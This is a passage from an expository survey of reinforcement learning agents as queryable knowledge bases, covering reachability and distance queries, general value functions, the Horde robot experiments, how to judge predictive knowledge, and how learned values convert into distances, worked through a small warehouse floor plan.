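# Reinforcement learning agents as queryable knowledge bases

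## What it means to ask a reinforcement learning agent a question

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A warehouse robot trained this way can normally answer only one question, which is what to do next. If a worker asks it "Can you reach the loading dock from here?", it has no means of replying, even if it has driven to the dock many times. Zakershahrak (2025) gives this example in *Interpretable by Design* and argues that today's systems would have to drive the route or run a search that takes a lot of computation to find out, although their training has left much of the information somewhere inside them. Zakershahrak proposes building agents as queryable knowledge bases. Such an agent would still choose actions, but it would also take questions in a fixed form about which places are within reach, how far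 away they are, what they are worth and what an action would do. The aim is older than the phrase, and most of the evidence comes from work that does not use the phrase.

### States, actions and values

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for the robot consists of its own position and that of every obstacle. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The transition function $T$ is the true rule for how the state changes. $T(s,a)$ is one next state if the environment is deterministic, or a set of probabilities over several if it is stochastic. States, actions, the transition function, rewards and a discount factor make up a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical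 setting. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. Training aims, as Murphy (2024) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, at a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Many versions count later rewards for less: the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The value function then gives the discounted reward that the agent will collect on average if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$:

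$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s, \pi \,\right]$$

A close relative, the Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, gives the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

Agents differ in whether they learn anything that resembles $T$. A model-based agent learns an approximation of it, called a world model, and can use it to try out actions before taking them. A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function directly from experience and has no component dedicated to predicting the next state. The warehouse question is easier to put to a model-based agent, because one can search its model for a route to the dock, though the search takes time and errors in the model carry over to the result. A model-free agent's answer has to be inferred from values or choices that were learned for another purpose. The distinction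 is not sharp. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even a policy may contain an implicit model, since acting well often depends on capturing some of the environment's dynamics.

### Four families of query

Zakershahrak treats question-answering as a function that takes a state and a query and returns an answer, with a separate type of answer for each type of query. The setting is deterministic, so each action has one definite result and a question about reachability has one correct answer, whether or not anyone drives the route. If the robot's wheels sometimes slipped, "Is the dock reachable within six steps?" would become a question about probability, and the probability would depend on how the robot drives.

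A small floor plan can illustrate all four families. It has twelve squares, in columns A to D from west to east and rows 1 to 3 from north to south. A wall fills B2 and B3, so the only way out of column A is through B1. The robot starts at A3, in the south-west corner. The loading dock is at C3, just beyond the wall, and a charging point is at D1, in the north-east corner. The robot moves one square north, south, east or west, and stays where it is if it tries to move into the wall or off the floor. Entering the dock gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

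Point queries return a single value or action for a given state, or for a state and an action. For example, we can ask which way the robot should go at A3, and the answer is north. We can also ask what A3 is worth under a policy that takes the shortest route. That route runs A2, A1, B1, C1, C2, C3, so the reward arrives on the sixth move and is discounted five times, giving $V^{\pi}(A3) = 10 \times 0.9^5 \approx 5.90$. Driving east into the wall first wastes one step, so $Q^{\pi}(A3, \text{east}) = 0.9 \times 5.90 \approx 5.31$.

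Set queries return a collection of states. The main one is the reachable set $R_H(s)$, which contains every state the agent can reach from $s$ in at most $H$ actions. From A3, the agent can reach A3, A2, A1, B1 and C1 within four steps. Within six, it can also reach C2, D1, C3 and D2, which leaves D3 as the only open square out of range. Zakershahrak also lists a safety query, for the states that are "reachable and safe", but the definition leaves unclear whether "safe" describes the destination or the whole route. Suppose people are working at C2. The dock is safe, but every six-step route to it crosses C2, and the route that avoids C2 through column D takes eight steps. The dock therefore belongs in the six-step answer only if "safe" describes just the destination.

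Path queries are about how to get from one state to another. A path query can return the temporal distance, which is the smallest number of steps needed to reach $g$ from $s$, $d(s,g) = \min\{h : g \in R_h(s)\}$. For example, the temporal distance from A3 to the dock is 6. A path query can also return the route itself.

Comparative queries rank options. From A3, the charging point is nearer than the dock, at five steps rather than six, even though the dock looks much closer on the plan. The dock is worth more, because it is the only goal that gives a reward. These two rankings are opposite, so a comparative query has no definite answer until someone specifies what to compare. Among the actions available at A3, north ranks first and the other three are tied, since each of them runs into an obstacle.

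These families overlap heavily. The exact reachable sets for every $H$ determine every distance, and the distances determine which goal is nearer. But when a network learns to estimate each quantity from examples, its estimates may not be consistent with each other.

### What is possible, what the agent can do and what it will do

"Can you reach the charging point?" sounds like one question. People may mean at least three different things by it.

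A question about whether the robot can reach the charging point at D1 may be about the world, the agent's ability, or what the agent will do under its current task. In the world, D1 is reachable from A3 in five steps because some sequence of five moves leads there, whoever makes them, so the answer depends only on $T$. The agent's ability is whether this robot arrives when someone sets D1 as its goal, which depends on what training has produced. If training never set a goal in column D, and the robot drives as far as C1 and stops when given D1 as its goal, then the charging point is reachable in the world, but not by this agent. If the current task is to reach the dock, a robot on the shortest route turns south at C1 and never enters column D, even if it could.

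An agent that gets to D1 proves that D1 is reachable. An agent that fails to get there proves nothing about the world.

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) draw a similar distinction in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*. In their example, a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the agent's actions are keystrokes. A list of keystrokes is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the agent can defeat the monster. Defeating the monster is a capability, which depends on the agent's planning and learning algorithms. Updating those algorithms can add or remove capabilities without changing the keystrokes or, as long as the game's rules stay the same, the reachable set.

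The "you" in Zakershahrak's warehouse question suggests that it is about the robot's ability, but the formal definition describes only what is possible in the world. Neither $R_H(s)$ nor $d(s,g)$ contains a policy, whereas $V^{\pi}$ and $Q^{\pi}$ change whenever the policy changes. A robot could therefore correctly answer "yes" about the loading dock and then fail to get there. A dispatcher deciding whether to send the robot needs to know about its ability. A safety engineer may care most about possibility, because no policy, however badly trained, will enter a square that no sequence of actions can reach.

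Testing ability also requires a way to give the agent a goal. A goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, takes the goal as an input, so one policy can be used for many goals. Without that input, the agent performs the task it learned in training, and an observer can only record where it goes.

### Entailed answers and estimated answers

The term "knowledge base" comes from an older branch of artificial intelligence, in which engineers write facts and rules as sentences in a formal language. In *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984), Hector Levesque proposed characterising such systems by the questions they answer and the facts they accept, regardless of how they store them. On that view, a neural network could count as a knowledge base even though it stores no sentences. But the network is less like a traditional knowledge base in what makes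 an answer correct.

In a classical knowledge base, the stored sentences determine the correct answer to a query. Brachman and Levesque (2005) say in their lecture slides that a set of sentences entails another sentence if that sentence is true under every interpretation that makes the whole set true. A reasoning procedure is sound if it returns only entailed sentences and complete if it returns all of them. As Poole and Mackworth explain in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, "no" means that the proposition does not follow from what the system holds, though it may still be true. Suppose someone stores the floor plan as a list of adjoining open squares, adds a rule for chaining moves together, and forgets the pair B1 and C1. Asked whether the dock is reachable from A3, the system answers "no", even though the dock is reachable. The system has reasoned correctly from its list, and anyone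 who reads the list can find the gap.

A trained network has numerical weights instead of sentences. It returns an estimate for every input it can process, even one unlike anything in its training, and it has no equivalent of "this does not follow" unless its designers add a way to abstain. Its outputs can also contradict each other. For the dock, one output might give a probability of 0.9 that it lies within five steps while another gives a distance of 6.2, but a state in $R_H(s)$ has by definition a distance of at most $H$. Zakershahrak adds a term to the training objective that penalises violations of this rule. Such a penalty can make contradictions rarer, but it cannot rule them out in states the network was not trained on.

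An agent can give contradictory answers even about a single quantity. True values obey the Bellman equation, which in a deterministic environment is $V^{\pi}(s) = r + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')$, where $r$ is the reward for the policy's next move and $s'$ is the state it leads to. On the floor plan, A2 is worth 6.56 and A3 is worth 0.9 times that, or 5.90. Suppose a learned value function is right about A2 but gives 5.2 for A3. Someone who instead uses the agent's model to step from A3 to A2, looks up the value there and discounts it gets 5.90.

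Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use this defect to measure an agent's uncertainty. An agent with a learned model and a learned value function can estimate the value of a state in many ways, by running the model for zero, one, two or more steps before applying the value function. If both components were exact, all the estimates would agree, so their disagreement serves as a measure of what the agent has not learned, and it requires no extra networks. In a small gridworld, the researchers left a corner state out of the training data and mapped the resulting disagreement, which spread more widely as they ran the model for one, two and then twenty steps. They report that the signal helps with exploration, acting safely in unfamiliar conditions, and planning.

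Farquhar and colleagues also train the model and value function to agree directly in *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021). The two can agree and still be wrong, though. A model that predicts no reward anywhere and a value function that is zero everywhere satisfy the Bellman equation, but both are wrong about the dock. Conflicts in a network are also easy to miss. In classical logic, an inconsistent knowledge base entails every sentence, so its owners have to repair it, whereas a network with conflicting outputs keeps running and nobody notices the conflict unless they compare the outputs.

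### Where the answers can come from

The most direct source of answers is a set of predictions that the agent learns specifically to answer questions. Examples include general value functions, which extend the value function from reward to any chosen signal, and Zakershahrak's network, which has a separate module for each kind of query. A goal-conditioned value function is a less direct source. The agent learns it to help choose actions, but its estimates depend on how soon the agent can reach a goal, so they contain information about reachability and distance.

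The agent's choices can also supply answers. Richens and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the policy by setting goals and inspecting the actions that follow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observability and stochasticity. Finally, researchers try to decode facts about the environment from the agent's internal activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network as it runs.

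The meaning of an answer depends on which of these sources it comes from. A prediction trained for the purpose may be accurate yet have no influence on what the agent does. It is then correct but not faithful, because it does not reflect the knowledge that drives the agent's actions. Facts decoded from activations may also be unfaithful in this way. Choices are inherently tied to action, but they reveal little about goals that the agent cannot pursue.

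Advocates hope that queries will make agents easier to interpret, verify and work with. A developer could look up what an agent has learned about its surroundings instead of guessing it from behaviour, and Richens and colleagues connect their result to keeping agents safe and interpretable. Zakershahrak expects answers about reachability to enable formal verification in safety-critical systems, but a learned estimate does not by itself provide the guarantee that a proof needs. Verma and colleagues warn that when people who work with an imperfect system poorly understand its limits, the result can be unproductive use or serious accidents. They add that most non-experts hesitate to question a new AI tool and often do not know what to ask, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on users' questions. Zakershahrak argues that a warehouse robot that answers questions about reachability accurately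 is more valuable than an opaque one that navigates slightly better. This is a judgement about what users need, but the preprint's experiments, on grids of at most 32 by 32 squares, involved no users.

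## Knowledge stored as predictions

An agent can learn to answer questions the way it learns a value function, by making predictions and correcting them from experience. A value function predicts reward, but the same mathematics works for any signal the agent can measure. For example, an agent can learn to predict how many steps will pass before its bumper touches something, which a warehouse worker might want to know. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) presents a robot architecture built on this idea, with the general value function as its basic unit.

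### Writing a question as a value function

To put a question in this form, someone has to specify three things, known as the question parameters. The policy $\pi$ is the behaviour that the question is about. The cumulant $C$ is the signal to add up. The continuation function $\gamma(s)$ replaces the constant discount factor and determines when the adding stops. It is 1 in states where the sum should go on and 0 in states where it should end. A value in between gives the sum a chance of ending at each step, so a value of 0.95 means a 5% chance and an average horizon of 20 steps. The general value function is then

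$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, C_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1} C_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2} C_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s,\ \pi \,\right]$$

where $\gamma_{t+1}$ is short for $\gamma(S_{t+1})$. If the cumulant is the reward and $\gamma$ is constant, this is the ordinary value function $V^{\pi}$. Sutton and colleagues also include an outcome $z(s)$, which counts once, when the sum ends. Adding $(1-\gamma(s))\,z(s)$ to the cumulant has the same effect.

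Suppose the warehouse robot is at A1, in the north-west corner of the floor plan, and a worker asks how many steps it will take to reach the east wall if it drives straight east. The policy is "always east", and the cumulant is 1 on every step, so the sum counts steps. The continuation function is 0 at D1, the square beside the wall, and 1 everywhere else. The answer would be 3 if the wheels never slipped, but suppose each attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. From C1, the expected number of steps satisfies $v(C1) = 1 + 0.2\,v(C1)$, because each attempt takes one step and has a 20% chance of failing. This gives 1.25. The same reasoning gives 2.5 for B1 and 3.75 for A1.

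Asking a different question only requires changing the settings. The table includes two questions that Sutton and colleagues use and two from *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, by Modayil, White and colleagues.

| Question | Policy | Cumulant | Continuation | Outcome at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many more moves will this game last? | The player's usual play | 1 | 1 until the game ends | 0 |
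| How long do I need to stop? | Always brake | 1 | 1 until the wheel is almost still | 0 |
| How much power will I use before the light sensor saturates? | The robot's usual behaviour | Motor current times voltage | 0.95 until the sensor saturates | 0 |
| How hot will motor 2 be when the light sensor saturates? | The robot's usual behaviour | 0 | 0.95 until the sensor saturates | Temperature of motor 2 |

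The answer parameters determine how the agent learns its prediction. They include the learning rule, its settings and the features, which are numbers the learner computes from sensor readings. The robots in this line of work mostly use tile coding, which divides a sensor's range into intervals and outputs a 1 for the interval containing the current reading and a 0 for each of the others. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features, so a learner whose only feature is a constant makes the same prediction in every situation until its weights change, however good its learning rule is.

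The usual rule is temporal-difference learning. After each step, it moves the old prediction a fraction of the way, called the step size, towards the sum of the cumulant that has just arrived and the prediction for the new state. For example, the robot's estimates might be 3.0 for B1 and 1.25 for C1, with a step size of 0.1. If the robot moves from B1 to C1, the sum is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, and the estimate for B1 falls to 2.925. If the wheels slip and it stays in B1, the sum is 1 + 3.0 = 4.0, and the estimate rises to 3.1. The corrections balance on average when the estimate reaches 2.5, the correct value, which the robot can learn without a model of its wheels or a person to tell it the answer.

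As with any value function, the answer holds only for the chosen policy. The probability that the robot reaches the loading dock from A3 while always driving east is 0, even though it could get there by another route. Answering a question about reachability therefore requires a prediction for a policy that tries to reach the goal, which a goal-conditioned value function can provide.

### One robot, many learners

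Horde consists of many separate learners called demons. Each learns to answer its own question from the same stream of sensor readings and actions. Prediction demons estimate what will happen under a given policy, while control demons learn a policy that maximizes a chosen signal. One demon's answer can be part of another's question. For example, one demon might learn "near an obstacle" as the probability of a strong bump within a few seconds of random movement, and another might then predict whether following a wall to its end leads to such a place.

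A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but its demons learn predictions about many. Off-policy learning makes this possible by using short stretches of experience when the robot's actions happen to match a question's policy. The common method weights each step by the probability of the action under the question's policy divided by its probability under the robot's actual behaviour. If the warehouse robot picks among four directions at random, each move east has a weight of 4 for the question about always driving east, and every other move has a weight of 0. Older learning rules can become unstable on such data, with learned weights that grow without limit. Horde uses newer gradient-based rules that avoid this instability, and their computation grows only in proportion to the number of features.

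The researchers tested the architecture on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot built to withstand hours of driving into walls. In one experiment, a demon learned to predict the time to an obstacle while the robot drove forwards, reversed and rested. Its only input was the front infrared sensor's reading, divided into 26 ranges, and its predictions closely matched the actual number of steps. Another demon predicted how long a spinning wheel would take to stop. It learned this on carpet, then adjusted when the researchers held the robot in the air and again when they put it on a wooden floor.

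In a test of off-policy learning, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps of a tenth of a second, or just under three hours, while eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight came close to the best possible performance. A single demon that controlled the robot during its own training needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight one after another would have taken about twice as long. In the last experiment, a demon learned from 8.5 hours of random wandering to turn and drive straight towards a lamp, which the robot had never deliberately done in training.

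These experiments show that the method works on a physical robot, but they fall well short of building a broad store of knowledge. The two prediction experiments used one demon each, and the researchers chose different features and settings for every experiment. They also acknowledge that they only sketched how a robot might use what its demons learn.

### From eight demons to thousands

Modayil and colleagues tested whether the approach would scale. Their robot followed the walls of a small pen for 3 hours and 20 minutes while a laptop learned 2,160 predictions, updating all of them ten times a second. The predictions covered 53 sensor and software readings and 487 randomly chosen features, each over 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. By the end, every prediction had a smaller error than the best constant guess, and much of the improvement came in the first half hour. A constant guess is easy to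 beat on any single prediction, but beating it on all 2,160 with the same features and settings is a meaningful result. For one light sensor that the researchers studied in detail, the error nearly matched that of the best fixed weights computed afterwards.

They also applied the method to a robotic arm that trains amputees to use a prosthesis. The user can move only one joint at a time and has to step through a fixed list to select the next. After 15 minutes of learning, the system could often predict which joint the user would choose. They calculated from recorded data that reordering the list by these predictions would cut switching time from 9.98 minutes, for the best fixed order, to 8.49 minutes, but nobody used the reordered list.

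*Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2018) extended these predictions from what the robot was already doing to behaviour it was not following. It combined 53 sensors, three time scales and five simple policies, such as driving forward or rotating clockwise, to make 795 questions. The robot moved at random for 7.3 hours, breaking off every few seconds to follow one of the five policies so that the researchers could compare predictions with results. On average, the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation in the results, though earlier runs with more aggressive settings had diverged.

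The tests took up half of the robot's time, and they become impractical as the number of policies grows. For their largest experiment, with 1,000 questions about 1,000 randomly generated policies, White and colleagues replaced the tests with an estimate of the projected Bellman error. This error measures how far each prediction differs from the next signal plus the next prediction, counting only the part of the difference that the features can express. The estimate fell for the 1,000 questions, but nobody checked the answers against what the robot would actually have experienced. In an earlier run with 265 questions, the estimate had roughly tracked the error in real tests, which is some reason to trust it.

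### Accurate but useless

Sutton and colleagues propose extending general value functions to "a theory of all world knowledge". In their account, the question parameters define a quantity exactly, the learned estimate is the knowledge, and the estimate is accurate to the extent that it matches the quantity. A robot can check a prediction itself by following the policy and observing what happens, whereas a classical knowledge base depends on people to connect its symbols to the world and correct wrong entries.

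Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, argue that accuracy is not enough to make a prediction knowledge. Philosophers have traditionally required knowledge to be justified as well as true, which excludes lucky guesses. A predictor that outputs random numbers will sometimes be exactly right, so accuracy at one moment is weak evidence of knowledge. Checking every state would solve this problem, but it is not feasible on a real robot, and nothing in the world determines which smaller set of states should count. They compare this with Alvin Goldman's example of a traveller in a region full of fake barn fronts who happens to look at the one real barn, and so forms a true belief only by luck.

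One example uses recordings of a person controlling a robotic arm. Two learners use the same question parameters but different features to predict the elbow angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. One learner's prediction rises and falls before the elbow angle does. The other's only follows the current angle, yet it has the smaller error.

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, use a thought experiment to show that a prediction with less error can be less useful. A signal jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back. The task is to predict its discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.3$. This discount puts 70% of the total weight on the next step, so the correct answer looks much like the signal shifted slightly earlier. An estimator that repeats the signal's last value is wrong only around the two jumps, so it can accumulate less error overall than one that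 anticipates both jumps but gets the height slightly wrong. If the signal is a collision, though, only the anticipating estimator is useful, because the other's output changes only after the crash has happened.

They then show the damage spreading in Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks. The agent moves around a square pen and receives 100 randomly chosen pixels of its view, plus a signal for whether it is touching something. It learns to predict whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. Two further predictions, for what it would touch after turning left or right, use the first prediction as their cumulant. One version of the touch prediction uses tile-coded features. The other has a single constant feature, so its prediction can only rise when the agent touches a wall and fall afterwards.

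Over 250,000 steps and 30 trials, the constant version had the lower error on a measure called RUPEE. Like the measure of White and colleagues, RUPEE estimates the projected Bellman error, which leaves out error that the features cannot express. A constant feature can express almost nothing, so RUPEE left out almost all of its error. The predictions built on it were badly wrong. When the agent approached a wall and turned left, which put the wall on its right, the touch-left prediction still indicated a wall on the left. Even then, RUPEE differed only slightly between the good and bad versions. The researchers could see the failure because the pen was simple enough for them to work out the right answers.

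As a remedy, Kearney and colleagues propose looking at the learning process. They give each weight its own step size and adjust it automatically. The step size grows when successive corrections push the weight in the same direction and shrinks when they do not. They score each feature by $|w|/\alpha$, the magnitude of its weight divided by its step size. A high score means the prediction relies heavily on the feature and the weight has settled. In Minecraft, this score separated the tile-coded touch prediction from the constant one, as well as the left and right predictions built on them. Step sizes alone had failed to distinguish the two touch predictions late in training.

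This is encouraging, but the test was easy because a predictor with one constant feature is about as bad as a predictor can be. The experiment doesn't show whether the score would detect a predictor whose features carry some information but not enough. The agent also never used its predictions to choose actions, so the study measures only how useful they are for making other predictions.

### Predicting how far to trust a prediction

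A person who gets an answer from an agent also needs to know how much to rely on it. Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, propose that the agent learn this in the same format, with further general value functions whose cumulants come from its own learning process. They suggest three measures:

- Visitation uses a constant cumulant and indicates how much experience the agent has of a state.
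- Expected error takes the squared temporal-difference error of another prediction as its cumulant. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out.
- Variance indicates how much the outcome itself fluctuates.

The measures can disagree, so the researchers recommend using several. In their example, a robot on a 3-by-3 grid predicts the colour of the walls around it, which it can observe only by moving into them. The colour of the upper wall keeps changing. The robot spends most of its time in the upper-left corner, so visitation there is high for both upward and leftward moves. But the expected error is high only for the upward prediction, so the robot should trust its prediction about the left wall and distrust the one about the upper wall. Low confidence could be a reason to explore where mistakes do little harm, or to stop where they are dangerous.

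This is a position paper with a toy example, and it does not test calibration. The confidence measures are also learned estimates, so they can be wrong in unfamiliar states, where people most need them. An error-based measure would give high confidence to the estimator that repeats a signal's last value, because its errors are rare.

### Who chooses the questions

The robot experiments used questions that engineers had written or that a program had generated by combining sensors, policies and time scales. There are infinitely many possible questions, and most are worthless. In *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making* (2021), Kearney, Günther and colleagues let the agent choose its own questions. Their method adjusts the question parameters in the direction that improves the agent's decisions. In an environment where the current observation leaves out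 part of the state, the agent found predictions that supplied the missing information and performed about as well as with questions picked by experts. Researchers have since used the approach elsewhere, including in *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026), which describes self-generated questions as a way to improve an agent's internal representation.

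Sutton's recent OaK proposal, short for "options and knowledge", goes further in the same direction with a design for an agent that keeps learning throughout its life. An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop following it, which correspond to two of the question parameters, $\pi$ and $\gamma$. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five steps that the agent repeats. It constructs a feature, sets itself the task of achieving that feature, learns an option to achieve it, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with the model. If the warehouse robot had formed a feature that marks the loading dock, its model might predict that the matching option ends at C3 after about six steps. Horde's designers had left planning with such models to future work. OaK also gives every weight its own learned step size, as the remedy from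 Kearney and colleagues does.

OaK is still mostly a plan. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton defined knowledge as "a belief about options" and admitted he has no large-scale examples to show. He said the main obstacle is that neural networks do not yet reliably learn continually. He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the work (Nichols, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, 2026).

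Continual learning would also change an agent's stored answers over time. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent can hold only rough approximations, suited to the part of the world it is currently in. The stopping-time demon is a small example, since its answer for carpet was wrong once the robot stood on wood. If Sutton is right, someone who checks an agent's answers today will have to check them again after it has learned more or moved somewhere else.

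People probably could not understand many of the answers, either. "Time to an obstacle" makes sense to a worker only because engineers picked an infrared threshold that roughly corresponds to being close to something. A prediction about one of the 487 random features in the study by Modayil and colleagues means nothing to anyone who does not know how the software constructs that feature. A worker would need labels to find the right prediction, although Kearney and Pilarski count it as an advantage that predictive knowledge needs no human labels. Questions that an agent invents to improve its own performance are likely to be even harder to understand, because the selection process does not favour questions that people care about. Some researchers have built explanations for people from predictions, but they used signals that people chose. Before the robot could answer the worker's question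 about the loading dock, someone would have to define "at the loading dock" in terms of what the robot's sensors detect.

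## Reading reachability, distance and dynamics from value functions

Horde needed a separate learner for every question, but a goal-conditioned value function covers many goals with one network. If the reward depends only on reaching the goal, one can convert the function's estimates into distances and use those to work out reachable sets and, in some cases, what each action does.

### Turning a value into a distance

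Suppose the environment is deterministic and the robot earns a reward of 1 on arriving at a goal $g$ and nothing anywhere else. The best possible policy takes a shortest route. If that route has $d$ steps, the reward is worth $\gamma^d$ at the start. Writing $V^*$ for the value under the best possible policy gives

$$V^*(s,g) = \gamma^{d(s,g)} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad d(s,g) = \frac{\log V^*(s,g)}{\log \gamma}$$

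Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, nearer goals have higher values. The states within $H$ steps are therefore exactly those whose value is at least $\gamma^H$:

$$R_H(s) = \{\, g : V^*(s,g) \ge \gamma^H \,\}$$

On the floor plan, the dock is six steps from A3, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its value is $0.9^6 \approx 0.531$. (In the original task, the reward came with the sixth move, so it was discounted only five times.) Only five squares meet the four-step threshold of $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, and counting moves gives the same five.

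Many agents learn from a penalty of 1 per step instead of a reward at the end. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert value to distance in this case too. The optimal value $V^*$ at distance $d$ from the goal is $-(1-\gamma^d)/(1-\gamma)$, so $1 + (1-\gamma)V^*$ equals $\gamma^d$ and the same logarithm recovers $d$.

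An agent can learn such values from recordings of journeys that had no particular goal. In hindsight relabelling, the training program pairs a recorded state with another, often a later one from the same journey, and treats the second as the agent's goal. Bellman updates then join pieces of different journeys, so the network can learn about routes that no single journey covered.

Because $V^*$ is defined for the best possible policy, the distance it gives describes the world and not the agent's ability. A trained network only approximates $V^*$ from recordings, so it can miss a route that no recording covers. Even when the network has estimated a route correctly, the policy trained alongside it may fail to follow that route.

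### How a small error becomes a large one

The logarithm magnifies errors in small values, such as those of distant goals. The table shows the effect of a 0.01 error in the estimated value when $\gamma = 0.99$.

| True distance | True value | Distance if the estimate is 0.01 too low | Distance if it is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.818 | 21.2 | 18.8 |
| 100 steps | 0.366 | 102.8 | 97.3 |
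| 300 steps | 0.049 | 322.7 | 281.5 |
| Unreachable | 0 | None | 458 |

The same underestimate of 0.01 adds about 1 step to a distance of 20 steps and about 23 to a distance of 300. For a small value error $\varepsilon$, the distance error is roughly $\varepsilon\,\gamma^{-d}/|\log\gamma|$, which grows exponentially with $d$. Beyond about 458 steps, the underestimate makes the estimated value negative, so its logarithm is undefined.

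Unreachable goals are the most serious problem. Their true value is exactly 0, but a network seldom outputs exactly 0, and any positive output converts into a finite number of steps. A goal counts as reachable by the robot within 500 steps if its value is at least $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$, so an error of 0.007 is enough to make a sealed room count as reachable. Opryshko and colleagues clip the values before converting them, to avoid infinite distances. With their settings and $\gamma = 0.99$, no distance can exceed about 1,146 steps, so the converted distance cannot show that a goal is unreachable.

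A discount factor closer to 1 improves distance estimates for faraway goals but makes them less precise for nearby ones. With $\gamma = 0.999$, underestimating the value by 0.01 adds about 14 steps to the estimated distance for a goal 300 steps away and about 10 steps for one 20 steps away.

### Trusting only short distances

Opryshko and colleagues found that learned distances are much more reliable over short ranges, and built a route planner based on this finding. They tested it on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated mazes and object-handling tasks in which agents learn from fixed recordings. In the mazes, a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid robot has to reach a distant position. Some datasets, labelled "stitch", contain only short journeys, so an agent has to combine several to cross the maze.

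The planner samples 4,000 states from the recordings and uses the agent's value function to estimate the distance between every pair. Some estimates are what the researchers call "wormholes", short distances between places separated by a gap or a wall. An ordinary shortest-path search would route through these errors, so the planner replaces any distance $x$ at or above a threshold $\tau$ with $x \cdot 1000^{x/\tau}$. With $\tau = 24$, a single jump of 48 steps counts as 48 million, whereas three hops of 16 steps count as 48 in total. The search then finds a chain of short hops, and the agent's existing policy drives from each state to the next without further training.

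In the largest point maze with stitch data, the planner raised the success rate of HIQL, an agent that sets its own intermediate goals, from 0.0% to 80.9%. In the matching humanoid maze, HIQL went from 4.4% to 78.1%. On object-handling tasks the gains were at most 2 percentage points, because the recordings held few states between the start and the goal. In the full results, one agent's success rate fell from 62.0% to 40.1% in a medium-sized ant maze, although the researchers describe the planner as harmless where it can't help.

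These success rates are weak evidence that the learned distances are accurate. When the researchers replaced them with straight-line distances that ignore walls, HIQL still reached 83.0% in the large point maze and 72.6% in the humanoid maze. The sampled states all lie in places the agent has been, so a short straight line between two of them probably rarely crosses a wall. The learned distances did clearly better in the large ant maze, at 78.6% against 60.2%.

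### Distances that cannot contradict each other

Shortest distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that going by way of a third place $w$ can never be shorter than the shortest route:

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

This is because driving to $w$ and then to $g$ is one way of getting to $g$. On the floor plan, the dock is 6 steps from A3, but 8 steps by way of the charging point (5 steps, then 3). In terms of values, the rule is $V^*(s,g) \ge V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g)$.

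Distances may differ in the two directions, though. If a gate were added between B1 and C1 that opened only eastwards, the robot could still get from A3 to C1 in four steps, but it could never get back. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but need not be symmetric.

An ordinary network can break this rule. Opryshko and colleagues drew a million random triplets of states and checked the estimated distances between them. For HIQL and GCIQL, which learns a single goal-conditioned value function without intermediate goals, between 0.2% and 5.6% of the triplets broke the rule, by an average of 575 to 588 steps. Someone querying such an agent might get 30 steps for each of two legs of a trip, but more than 600 for the whole trip. Among triplets of nearby states, violations were more common but averaged only 1.2 to 3.1 steps.

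A network can avoid these contradictions by construction. It turns each state into a list of numbers and computes the distance between two lists $x$ and $y$ with a fixed formula. The metric residual network is one such design. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, use this version of it:

$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \max_{m}\ \max(0,\; x_{k,m} - y_{k,m})$$

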